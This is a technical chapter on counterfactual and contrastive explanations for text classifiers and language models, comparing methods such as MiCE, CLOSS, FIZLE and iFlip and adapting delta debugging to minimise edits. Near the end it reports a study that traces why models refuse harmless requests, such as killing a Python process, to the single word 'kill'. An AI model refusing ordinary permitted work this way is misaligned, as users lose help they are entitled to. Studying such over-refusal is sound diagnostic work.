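| Negative stories | sentence | 10 | 2.47; 2.16 | 2.40; 2.22 |

Most of the word explanations are a single word, and many prompts have several explanations. The search stops at five, so an average close to five suggests that many prompts have more.

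Such explanations can be hard to interpret. One headline in the political study was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". A separate classifier labelled eight of ten stories from each model right-leaning, and hiding the words in an explanation had to bring that number below five. For Llama, hiding "RFK" reduced it to three, as did hiding "accusation" and "after" together. For OLMo, hiding "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced it to zero, and hiding "challenges" or "to" reduced it to one.

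The word "Trump" could plausibly affect the politics of a story, but it is unclear why "to" would. A drop from eight to one is unlikely to be due to chance. The underscores may change the kind of text that OLMo writes, whichever word they replace. Five of the headline's ten words qualified as explanations, as one would expect if almost any edit had this effect. As a control, a developer could add underscores between two words without hiding anything.

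Goethals and colleagues checked whether the words in their explanations mattered in other headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to how often they appeared in prompts, then selected the 100 headlines that contained the most of these words from 21,382 unused ones. OLMo's stories were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for 100 random ones. The difference could come from the topics, since names such as "Trump" and "Netanyahu" occur mainly in political news. But when they kept the topics the same and replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the rate fell to 31.4%, so the wording itself probably had an effect. They did not test whether replacing a comparable set of other words would also reduce the rate.

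The sentiment study included that kind of comparison, and the results were less impressive. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences PCE-1 identified lowered it to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself, rather than from the choice of sentences. The random sentences included one from the explanation in 31.6% of cases, which may have narrowed the gap.

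In the toxicity study, Goethals and colleagues had a language model write new prompts around five words. OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0% of the time when the words came from explanations, and 2.3% of the time when they came from anywhere in the prompts that most often led to toxic text. The researchers report no significance test for this small difference.

A developer can use PCE-1 on a wrong answer by scoring the share of replies that differ from the gold label. For a ten-word text and ten runs per version, testing the original and the ten versions with one word hidden takes 110 runs. Testing every pair of hidden words takes 450 more. Long documents are impractical to test this way unless the developer hides whole sentences or paragraphs first. If hiding any part of the input makes no difference, the wrong answer may be the model's default. Goethals and colleagues make this point about political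 leaning, which some models show whatever the prompt. The input may also lack something, which neither hiding nor deleting words can reveal.

### Searching for substitutes without gradients

Gilo and Markovitch's program, TCE-Search, can replace, insert and delete words without access to the predictor's gradients. It gets replacements from a language model trained on texts with the contrast label and from lists of words that are unusually common in such texts. At each step, it chooses which edited text to develop further by calculating

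f = (1 − w) · g + w · h

and taking the text with the lowest f. Here g is the distance from the original, such as the edit size. The term h measures how far the probability of the contrast label, p, still is from the required threshold τ:

h = max(0, (τ − p) / τ).

The weight w starts at 1, so the program initially ignores the size of the edit and searches for the fastest way to reach the contrast label. It then repeatedly halves w and searches again for an edit closer to the original. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the program is comparing two edits of the thirteen-word review. A one-word edit has raised the probability of "positive" to 0.30, which gives h = 0.4, and a three-word edit has raised it to 0.45, which gives h = 0.1. With w = 1, the program develops the three-word edit because its h is lower. With w = 0.25, f is about 0.16 for the one-word edit and 0.20 for the three-word edit,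 so the program develops the one-word edit.

TCE-Search always returns a text with the contrast label, because it starts from the most similar training text that already has that label and returns that text if it finds nothing better. Such a result is a valid counterfactual by Gilo and Markovitch's definition, but it explains very little about the model's answer if, for example, it is a different person's review of a different restaurant.

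Gilo and Markovitch compared TCE-Search with MiCE on sentiment datasets, using Ross and colleagues' IMDB predictor and texts of up to 256 words. TCE-Search made smaller edits on film reviews, averaging 0.207 against 0.256 for MiCE. On Yelp business reviews, MiCE made much smaller edits, averaging 0.266 against 0.56. An average of 0.56 means more than half the words changed, and TCE-Search may often have fallen back on a training text. TCE-Search had a budget of 2,000 calls to its language models, well above what MiCE needs. This gave it an advantage on film reviews and makes its Yelp result look worse.

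*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2022) presents CAT, a program designed to avoid training an editor for every dataset. CAT finds important words with a method such as gradients, then uses an ordinary BERT language model to suggest replacements or insertions. It favors edits that clearly change only a few of the text's subtopics. For the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", CAT changed "file" to "tax", and the predictor's answer went from "Sci-Tech" to "Business". CAT also reported that the edit had added the subtopics entertainment and politics and removed cryptography. CAT chooses the new class itself, so a developer who wants to explain a wrong answer would have to restrict that choice to the gold label.

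### Comparing word substitution with language models

The results from Ross and colleagues and from Goethals and colleagues come from different tasks and models, so they do not show which method is better. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) tested five methods on the same BERT classifiers, using 1,000 items from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

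Two of the methods use gradients to help substitute words. HotFlip, originally a way to attack classifiers, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible substitute would change the output, and ignores whether the new text makes sense. CLOSS has a language model propose plausible substitutes before it estimates their effect, then tests them in different combinations to see how much each one contributes. In this comparison, neither method could change more than 30% of the tokens.

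The other three methods have a language model write the edit. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and altered sentences. A user can request a type of change, such as negation. FIZLE prompts a general-purpose model, GPT-4-Turbo. Its "naive" version prompts only for a counterfactual, while its "guided" version first prompts the model to identify the important words.

McAleese and Keane measured the flip rate, the similarity of the two texts and the edited text's perplexity. The table lists them in that order. A similarity of 1 means that nothing changed. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text. A perplexity of 100 means that GPT-2's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Lower values indicate more natural text.

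| Method | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63%; 0.86; 653 | 88%; 0.92; 132 |
| CLOSS | 96%; 0.75; 489 | 99%; 0.95; 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35%; 0.53; 139 | 39%; 0.69; 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88%; 0.70; 277 | 42%; 0.77; 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85%; 0.72; 312 | 26%; 0.85; 80 |

CLOSS changed the answer most often on both datasets, but the language models produced more natural text. FIZLE came fairly close to CLOSS on film reviews but failed on most of the QNLI items. A likely reason is that it is easy, for people and for GPT-4-Turbo, to tell which words make a review positive or negative, but much harder to guess which words a particular classifier relies on to match questions with answers.

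McAleese and Keane attribute the gap on QNLI to gradients, which show what affects the classifier's output. But HotFlip and CLOSS also test many candidates on the classifier before they return one, while Polyjuice and FIZLE, as tested here, write an edit without running the classifier. The comparison doesn't separate these two advantages. Having a language model write many edits and running the classifier on each might close much of the gap without gradients. Gilo and Markovitch's method of comparison also suggests this, since they had Polyjuice write ten candidates for each text and kept the closest one that changed the answer.

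The QNLI result for Polyjuice is also problematic because Polyjuice often returned only a question, and McAleese and Keane had to add the original answer sentence before they could run the classifier. GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, so the FIZLE figures are weak evidence of what a current model can do.

Low perplexity can also be misleading. Polyjuice produced the most natural text on SST-2 partly because it rewrote so much of each original sentence, and a fluent rewrite does little to help a developer find what was wrong with the original.

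### Choosing a search method

Developers who run their own classifier can usually get its gradients, so they can use MiCE or CLOSS. For a hosted language model, the options are to hide text, search without gradients, or have another model write the edit. Hiding text is a sensible first step because it needs no training data and shows roughly which part of the input matters. If developers suspect the problem is something missing from the input, they need a method that can insert text.

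The number of runs matters most when each one costs money or when the predictor's answers vary. A method that needs 420 candidates for a stable classifier would need 4,200 runs if varying answers meant testing each candidate ten times. Testing each candidate once or twice, then repeating the test only for the most promising ones, would take fewer runs.

| Method | Needs gradients? | Labels or training texts | Work per input | Can insert text? |
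|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Yes | Training texts; the predictor can supply the labels | Up to 420 candidates | Yes |
| CLOSS, as tested in 2024 | Yes | None beyond the contrast label | Many combinations of substitutes | No, only substitutes words |
| CAT | Usually, to choose the words | Texts with subtopic labels, which can come from another dataset | Several candidates for each changed word | Yes |
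| Martens and Provost's word removal | No | None | At least one run per word; 189 or more to remove 6 of 34 | No |
| PCE-1 | No | None, but needs a way to score replies | 10 or 100 runs for each version of the prompt | No |
| TCE-Search | No | Labelled training texts | Adjustable; 2,000 language-model calls in the main tests | Yes |
| FIZLE | No | None | One or two requests to a language model, plus a run to check the edit | Yes |

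## Asking a language model to write the edit

Instead of using the search program, a developer can ask a language model in plain words for an edit, as FIZLE does. If the language model writes the edit without running the predictor, the edit may reflect what usually separates the labels rather than what this predictor responds to, so the developer has to check it.

Developers ask for such edits in two situations. In the first, the language model edits an input for a different model, such as a small classifier, that makes the predictions. In the second, a language model answers a question, and the developer asks the same model how the input would have to change for its answer to be different. This second kind of edit is a *self-generated counterfactual*. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that predicts a high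 risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a clinician asks what would have to be different, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. This prediction about its own behaviour may be false, and the clinician can test it by resubmitting the patient's details with a blood pressure of 110.

### Requesting and checking an edit

The procedure is the same in both situations:

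1. Give the editor the original text, the predictor's answer and the contrast label. Ask for the smallest change that would produce the contrast label, and state which parts of the input the editor may change.
2. Run the predictor on the edited text in a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains only the original prompt with the edited text in place of the old one.
3. If the predictor does not give the contrast label, reject the edit. Return it to the editor with the predictor's answer and ask for another.
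4. If the predictor gives the contrast label, save the edit and ask for a smaller one. Check every smaller version in the same way and keep the smallest that works.
5. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The fresh context matters whenever the predictor is a language model. Suppose a developer asks a model to rewrite the "dreaded" review so that its answer would have been "positive", then asks it to label the rewritten review in the same conversation. The model may answer "positive" because it was just asked for a positive review, or repeat "negative" because it gave that answer earlier. In both cases, the developer has changed both the review and the conversation and cannot tell which change produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues insist on a fresh context for this reason.

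*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) builds the rejection step into a method for finding the words that mattered most to a model's classification. The model writes an edit and then classifies it. If the label has changed, the model sees both texts and names the decisive words. If not, the edit is discarded and the model names them from the original text alone. The benefit was small. For long film reviews, rewriting the three words that GPT-4o chose with the help of an edit flipped its label in 46 of 100 cases, compared with 44 for words it chose without one.

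The request needs extra care when the original answer was wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) illustrates its prompts with the text "An animal is running outside." The model is asked whether this text *entails* that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field, that is, whether this must be true if the text is. It answers "yes", which is wrong, since the animal may not be a dog. It then changes "animal" to "cat" and answers "no". The edit suggests that the model had accepted "animal" as a match for "dog". But "cat" also makes the question easier, so the flip doesn't show what would have led the model to the right answer about an unspecified animal. When the contrast label is already correct for the original text, as it is here, the developer can ask the editor to keep the meaning the same.

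### Revising failed edits with iFlip

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a program that automates the first three steps. Three language models served as editors: OLMo2-7B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values learned in training. The main predictor was BERT, a much smaller model, with a separate version for each of three datasets: IMDb film reviews, AG News articles on four topics, and SNLI. SNLI pairs a *premise* with a *hypothesis*, and the predictor decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The editor could change only the premise in one test and only the hypothesis in another.

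If the first edit produces the contrast label, iFlip stops. Otherwise, the editor gets up to five chances to revise it, each time with one of these kinds of feedback:

- **Confidence:** the label that the predictor gave to the failed edit, and its probability.
- **Influential words:** a list of the words that contributed most to the predictor's answer, according to one of four scoring methods.
- **Written critique:** comments that the editor itself writes on its failed edit before revising it.

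A combined version supplies all of these. The next table compares iFlip with the naive version of FIZLE, which makes a single request to the same editor. Each cell gives the flip rate for the single request, then the rate for iFlip with written critiques.

| Editor | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5%; 98.4% | 30.8%; 73.5% | 30.5%; 63.8% | 40.4%; 77.0% |
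| Qwen3-32B | 68.4%; 98.0% | 16.4%; 73.2% | 45.4%; 59.6% | 52.4%; 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 92.4%; 99.6% | 41.6%; 90.0% | 40.2%; 56.6% | 53.4%; 68.0% |

These rates count any change of label, so they may overstate how often iFlip reached the contrast label, except on IMDb, which has only two labels. In one SNLI case, the hypothesis was "The girl is outside", and the editor had to change BERT's label from "neutral" to "contradiction". It moved the girl indoors, but the label changed to "entailment" instead, which would still count as a flip.

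Revision also explains less of the improvement on IMDb than the table suggests. OLMo2-7B averaged only 0.13 revisions per review, so most reviews must have flipped on the first attempt. Most of the improvement there probably comes from the better wording of the first request, which includes a hint about the task. On SNLI premises, the same editor averaged 2.2 revisions, and revising evidently contributed more.

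Wang and colleagues also ran iFlip with no feedback and with randomly chosen words in place of the influential ones, to find out which kind of feedback helped. When OLMo2-7B edited SNLI premises, the flip rate was 50.8% without feedback, 58.7% with influential words chosen by a method called SHAP, 63.8% with critiques, 66.0% with confidence and 67.2% with random words. Random words contain no information about the predictor, so their success suggests that much of the gain came from prompting the editor to try something different. On SNLI hypotheses, random words did slightly worse than no feedback, while confidence raised the flip rate from 77.8% to 82.6%. On AG News, OLMo2-7B took 7.3 hours with confidence feedback and 17.9 hours with critiques, which flipped slightly fewer answers.

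Stopping at the first success mattered more than the choice of feedback. When OLMo2-7B received confidence feedback and had to continue through every round, its flip rate fell from 96.4% to 67.7% on IMDb and from 66.0% to 34.0% on SNLI premises. Later revisions often undid an edit that had worked. In one case, the original hypothesis described a man making designs in the dirt outside, and the contrast label was "contradiction". The second version, "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", produced that label. The third version brought back the man outside, and BERT's answer returned to "neutral". A program that saves each successful edit can keep looking for a smaller one without this risk.

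More revision can also make an unsuccessful edit worse. One SNLI premise describes a ballerina standing on the toes of one foot with an arm in the air and a leg lifted behind her. The hypothesis is "The ballerina hates this." BERT answered "contradiction", and the editor had to change the premise to make it answer "neutral". Most readers would probably call the original pair neutral, because the premise doesn't mention how the ballerina feels. Over five rounds, the editor wrote in a look of concentration, a packed theatre, a sunrise in a park, a city stage and finally a beach full of people enjoying the day. The premise grew from 22 words to 74, and BERT answered "contradiction" every time.

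The pleasant details may have made matters worse, since a happy scene fits badly with "hates". That word may have caused the error, but the editor could not change it because it was in the hypothesis. Another edit to the premise might still work, since only one editor was tried and it failed just five times. If the text keeps growing but the answer stays the same, the developer should stop and either allow changes elsewhere or use one of the search programs.

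Results for one predictor also do not carry over to another. Llama's single-request edits to SNLI premises flipped BERT's answer 40.2% of the time, but the same edits flipped the answer of RoBERTa, a related model, 75.9% of the time. The RoBERTa rate was higher than that of any version of iFlip that Wang and colleagues tested on that model for this task. Developers who replace or retrain a predictor have to recheck old edits before using them as explanations.

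Three people also rated edits of ten AG News articles on a six-point scale. Overall satisfaction averaged 5.13 for iFlip with critiques and 2.93 for the single request. The difference is large, but the study was tiny, and it measured how good the explanations seemed, not whether readers could use them to predict or correct the classifier.

### Asking a model to explain its own answer

With ordinary text, there are usually too many possible edits to find the smallest one that works. Mayne and colleagues got around this by giving language models short descriptions generated from small tables. Each table contained every possible combination of its values:

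- **Income:** 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- **House prices:** 20 floor areas, five numbers of bedrooms, four of bathrooms and four of floors, or 1,600 houses. The model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease:** 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, or 1,936 patients. The model predicts whether a patient has heart disease.

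Each model first answered the question for every entry in the table, which gave a complete map of its decision boundary. When the model later proposed an edit, the researchers could look up the answer it had given for the edited description without seeing the request. They could also find the nearest entry that received the other answer. The predictions didn't need to be true, because the test concerned only what the model would answer.

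They measured the distance between two entries, a and b, by dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results:

d(a, b) = (1/p) Σ_k |a_k − b_k| / range_k,

where p is the number of features. The *excess distance* of a successful edit is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest entry that would have flipped the answer. Take an invented case in which a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with some years of college but no degree. Suppose the nearest flip is the same person with a bachelor's degree, two steps up the list of education levels. Ages span 79 years and education spans 23 steps, so the distance is (0/79 + 2/23) / 2 ≈ 0.043. If the model proposes a 45-year-old with a bachelor's degree, the distance is (15/79 + 2/23) / 2 ≈ 0.138. The excess distance is about 0.095, all of it due to the unnecessary change in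 age.

The researchers used two prompts. In the first, they asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been different. In the second, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how to calculate the distance. Each cell in the following table gives the flip rate, then the share of all inputs for which the model found a nearest flip exactly. The rows for individual models show results from the second prompt.

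| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.0%; 31.5% | 14.8%; 9.9% | 31.6%; 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2%; 8.8% | 10.3%; 7.3% | 25.3%; 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 10.5%; 3.9% | 12.8%; 11.6% | 33.7%; 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10.3%; 4.2% | 21.4%; 13.2% | 25.5%; 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.1%; 20.7% | 18.4%; 9.5% | 23.1%; 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5%; 31.1% | 19.3%; 11.2% | 19.2%; 10.3% |
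| o3 | 49.6%; 26.2% | 40.3%; 23.9% | 31.8%; 17.5% |
| Average, smallest change | 36.3%; 18.1% | 19.6%; 12.4% | 27.1%; 14.4% |
| Average, any change | 97.1%; 8.5% | 95.6%; 0.04% | 97.9%; 0.1% |

When asked for any edit that would flip their own answers, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary. The average excess distance was 0.13 for income and 0.36 for both house prices and heart disease, on a scale where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the table to the other. When o3 had to edit a house so that it would answer "above $1.5 million", it proposed the largest house in the table in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That edit is certain to work if o3 ever gives that answer, but it doesn't show where o3's boundary lies.

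When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the average flip rate on income fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The models now tended to change too little. Their successful edits had an average excess distance of only 0.02 to 0.03, but that average excludes the failed edits, which were the majority. A small excess distance also isn't good evidence that a model could locate its boundary. On house prices, about nine in ten of DeepSeek-R1 32B's successful edits were the smallest possible. A model that always made a tiny change would get a similar result, because its edits would succeed only for houses right next to the boundary.

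Mayne and colleagues checked whether the test itself could have caused these failures, for example because the boundary moved whenever the question was reworded. They had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every version. This rules out an unstable boundary as the main cause for that model on that dataset, but they did not repeat the check for the others. They also tried 20 rewordings of each request for an edit, using Llama and house prices, and these made little difference.

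Poor arithmetic can't explain why the two DeepSeek models and o3 failed. These models reason at length before answering, and in a multiple-choice test of whether they could calculate the distance, they picked the closest of four houses 98.7% to 100% of the time. The four models that answer without lengthy reasoning did so only 58% to 72% of the time.

The DeepSeek models write out their reasoning. The researchers read 30 samples from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found general remarks about the housing market, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. None of the samples mentioned what the model itself would answer for the edited house. In a second prompt, the researchers told the model to predict its own answer to at least five candidates before choosing one. The flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the written predictions were often wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect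 everything that produces a model's answer, but the failure of the second prompt suggests that the problem was not just a misunderstood request.

### Whether larger models do better

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at this task. For small edits, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest flip rate on income, o3 on house prices and DeepSeek-R1 32B on heart disease. Kalyvas and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a model's size most strongly influences whether it can flip its own answer.

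The study tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have marked the words that justify each label. The models answered "positive" or "negative" for reviews and "yes" or "no" for entailment. Each model classified a text, wrote a minimal edit to change its answer, and classified the edited text. The plain prompt requested the edit separately from the first classification, while the history prompt requested it in the same conversation. The rationale prompt first had the model list the words that had caused its answer and then allowed it to change only those words. The table gives the flip rates for the three prompts in that order.

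| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3%; 6%; 4% | 22%; 26%; 11% |
| Llama 3B | 44%; 48%; 46% | 21%; 25%; 25% |
| Llama 8B | 80%; 97%; 94% | 65%; 61%; 64% |
| Llama 70B | 82%; 96%; 89% | 87%; 91%; 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17%; 9%; 12% | 53%; 46%; 55% |
| Qwen 3B | 22%; 28%; 29% | 55%; 65%; 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 65%; 75%; 81% | 80%; 87%; 85% |
| Qwen 14B | 81%; 86%; 74% | 84%; 92%; 84% |
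| Qwen 32B | 92%; 94%; 82% | 95%; 96%; 90% |
| Qwen 72B | 94%; 85%; 83% | 94%; 95%; 92% |

Across all these results, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

The rationale prompt produced edits that looked more like human explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of each model's changes that fell within the words people had marked as evidence, and this share was highest with the rationale prompt in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. These edits also tended to stay closest to the original text. But they flipped the answer less often than edits from the history prompt in 13 of the 20 combinations. Compared with edits from the plain prompt, they flipped it more often in 11 combinations and less often in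 nine. For the three largest Qwen models, the rationale prompt had the lowest flip rate of the three prompts on both tasks. A likely reason is that a model's list of important words can leave out words that affect its answer, and the prompt then forbids changing them.

The two teams disagree about the effect of size partly because they tested different models. Most of the increase that Kalyvas and colleagues found occurs among models with fewer than 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model in the other study. From Qwen 32B to Qwen 72B, the flip rate rose in three of six comparisons and fell in the other three. A model with one billion parameters may fail because it can't follow the instructions or write a coherent negative review. Larger models overcome that problem without necessarily learning where their own boundaries are.

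The tasks also differ in how far a small edit can move the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes too, yet their larger models usually succeeded. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word but moves a review far towards "positive", so the model can succeed without locating its boundary exactly. In the house-price table, a small change is another 500 square feet, which changes the answer only if the house was already close to the boundary. Flipping a review also takes little self-knowledge, because a model that has learned what favourable reviews usually look like can probably flip its own answer and most other classifiers' answers. Neither team had a second model write the edits for comparison, which would have helped separate self-knowledge from general knowledge of the task.

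Kalyvas and colleagues also could not measure how close their edits came to the smallest possible ones. With the plain prompt, Qwen 72B's edited reviews differed from the originals by 22% on average, measured by edit distance. Changing a single word might have been enough in many of them. They acknowledge that their measure shows only how much of the original text survived. Their results therefore support using a large model to find an edit that works, but not assuming that edit is the smallest one.

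The newest model in either study is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and the Llama and Qwen models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested are older. Developers using a 2026 model should measure its flip rate on their own inputs, in fresh contexts, instead of relying on these figures.

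## Turning an edit into a testable cause

An edit that corrects a wrong answer is an experimental result, though it is easily mistaken for an explanation. Ross and colleagues illustrate debugging with an error on a question from RACE, one of the datasets they used to test MiCE. In the passage, George buys a small plane and takes his friend Mark up for half an hour of tricks. After they land, a shaken Mark thanks him for "those two trips". George is surprised, because they took only one, and Mark explains that it was his first and his last. The question asks how often Mark went up in George's plane. The right answer is "only once", but the predictor chose "twice".

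MiCE rewrote only the last few sentences. "Trips" became "tricks" in both places, and Mark now called the flight his first without calling it his last. MiCE also replaced "Yes" with "That's" and "answered" with "said". After these changes, the predictor answered "only once".

A developer could draw three conclusions from this, each broader than the one before:

- The observation: these changes together moved the predictor's answer from "twice" to "only once".
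- The local hypothesis: Mark's remarks about two trips misled the predictor on this passage.
- The broad hypothesis: the predictor handles non-literal language badly.

The experiment establishes only that the edit changed the predictor's answer. Ross and colleagues go further, writing that the edit reveals Mark's joke as a source of confusion. That is plausible, but MiCE made several changes at once, and the flip doesn't show which of them mattered. Ross and colleagues are more careful about the broad hypothesis, saying only that the edit might prompt a developer to investigate it. The predictor may understand most jokes and idioms and still get this one wrong.

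### Undoing the changes one at a time

The developer can sharpen the local hypothesis by removing the parts of the edit that did nothing:

1. Split the edit into separate changes, each of which leaves readable text when undone.
2. Undo one change, leave the others in place and run the predictor again.
3. If the predictor still gives the contrast label, leave that change out. If not, put it back.
4. Go through the remaining changes again until none of them can go.

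In the aeroplane passage, the two replacements of "trips" count as one change because George repeats Mark's words, which leaves four changes. Restoring "answered" would probably make no difference. If restoring "two trips" brought back the wrong answer and restoring any of the other wording did not, the developer could narrow the hypothesis to those two words. In these runs, only the answer "only once" should count as success. A smaller edit that produced "once or twice", another of the possible answers, would have replaced one error with another.

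The procedure can stop too early, as an invented case shows. Suppose an editor has corrected the classifier's answer to the "dreaded" review with four changes:

> I **awaited** this **movie** for weeks and then **never yawned** from start to finish.

The edit replaces "dreaded" with "awaited" and "film" with "movie", adds "never", and replaces "laughed" with "yawned". The table shows the classifier's answer for every combination of these changes. Each row covers two versions of the review, one with "film" and one with "movie", because the classifier gives both the same answer.

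| Changes made | Main wording | Right answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | dreaded … laughed | positive | negative |
| "awaited" | awaited … laughed | positive | positive |
| "never" | dreaded … never laughed | negative | negative |
| "yawned" | dreaded … yawned | negative | negative |
| "awaited", "never" | awaited … never laughed | negative | negative |
| "awaited", "yawned" | awaited … yawned | negative | negative |
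| "never", "yawned" | dreaded … never yawned | positive | negative |
| "awaited", "never", "yawned" | awaited … never yawned | positive | positive |

The developer starts with all four changes. Undoing "awaited" returns the prediction to "negative", so the developer keeps that change. Undoing "movie" doesn't affect the prediction, so it is dropped. Undoing "never" gives a review in which the writer yawned throughout, and undoing "yawned" gives one in which the writer never laughed. The classifier labels both negative, so the developer keeps these changes too. After one more run to recheck "awaited", the procedure ends with three changes and an edit size of 3/13 ≈ 0.23, although "awaited" alone would have been enough, with an edit size of 0.08.

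The procedure misses this because "never" and "yawned" cancel each other out, but either one alone makes the review unfavourable. The developer has to undo both at once to discover that both are unnecessary.

Testing every subset of the changes would avoid the problem, but this is practical for four or five changes and not for twenty. An edit made of n changes has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 15 for four changes and 1,048,575 for twenty. Undoing changes one at a time takes at most n(n + 1)/2 runs, or 210 for twenty changes.

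A compromise that takes few extra model runs is to also try each remaining change alone, which would have found "awaited" here. But this check misses cases where the answer flips only if two changes are made together. For example, "dreadful" and "tedious" might each be enough to make the model answer "negative" for a review. Undoing changes from the full edit handles this case correctly, because restoring either word brings back the wrong answer.

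Another option is to estimate how much each change contributes across many combinations. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, do this in CLOSS, using *Shapley values*. A change's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which someone could add the changes to the original. Counting "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, the values in the invented case are

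- "awaited": 4/6 ≈ 0.67
- "never": 1/6 ≈ 0.17
- "yawned": 1/6 ≈ 0.17
- "movie": 0.

These values are correct in suggesting "awaited" as the change to try alone. They don't show that the other two changes cancel out, because each value is an average and "never" helps in some orders and hurts in others. Calculating exact values also requires the model's answer for every combination of changes, so Pope and Fern estimate the values and use the estimates to guide a search.

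### Delta debugging

Programmers face the same problem when a large input crashes a program and most of the input is irrelevant. In 1999, the team behind the Mozilla web browser had so many unprocessed bug reports that it recruited volunteers to cut each one down by hand. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work with a method called *delta debugging*. In a draft of the same research, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller describes a crash that occurred when Mozilla printed a web page. Delta debugging reduced 95 mouse and keyboard actions to three in 82 test runs, and 896 lines of the page to one in another 57.

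The algorithm saves time by testing groups of changes before single ones. Applied to a contrastive edit, it works like this:

1. Divide the changes into two groups and test each group alone.
2. If one group produces the contrast label by itself, discard the other and start again with the successful group.
3. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the rest still works, discard the group that was left out and continue with the remaining groups.
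4. If nothing works, divide the changes into smaller groups and repeat, down to single changes.

In the invented review, the first group in text order is "awaited" and "movie". The classifier outputs "positive" for this pair and then for "awaited" alone, so delta debugging finds the smallest edit in two runs. It does not always need fewer tests than undoing changes one at a time. Zeller works through a case with eight changes in which the failure occurs only when the first, seventh and eighth are all present. Delta debugging takes 19 tests, compared with 255 for trying every non-empty subset, but undoing changes one at a time would take only nine. Testing changes in groups saves the most work when an edit is long and most of it is irrelevant. If one change out of 32 causes the failure regardless of which others are present, delta debugging needs at most ten tests. In the worst case, 32 changes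 take 1,120 tests.

Zeller guarantees only that the result is *1-minimal*, meaning that undoing any single remaining change loses the effect. Irreducibility is stricter, because it requires that no smaller part of the edit works. The two standards coincide if adding changes to a successful edit never makes it fail. In that case, if a smaller part worked, it would still work after all but one of the missing changes were added back, so the full edit would not be 1-minimal. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions of skills for AI agents, includes this condition in its description of the algorithm. Text edits often violate the condition. In the invented review, for example, "awaited" works, but adding "never" makes the edit fail.

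Two other lessons carry over from software. Removing characters from a program often left something the compiler could not read, so Zeller gave such tests a third outcome, "unresolved", alongside success and failure. A developer can also mark a test unresolved when undoing a change leaves broken grammar, and then undo that change together with its neighbour. Zeller also found that a reduced input could trigger a different crash from the original one. His method cut one input of about a thousand characters to two or three when any crash counted, but to more than fifty when the crash had to occur at the same point in the program.

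*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to cut down the worked examples in language model prompts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, use it to find out why models refuse harmless requests, such as "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The method removes sentences and then words for as long as the model keeps refusing. For this question, it left only "kill". When Zhou and colleagues replaced "kill" with "terminate" in the full question, the model answered.

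Zhou and colleagues reduced the input itself, whereas a developer with a contrastive edit reduces the difference between two inputs. They acknowledge that a model might refuse the single word "kill" for a different reason than it refused the full question, a weakness that the replacement test partly makes up for. They also note that one prompt may contain several such triggers and that their method returns only one. They call the result a minimal sufficient trigger and warn against treating it as the only root cause.

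### When the edit changes the right answer

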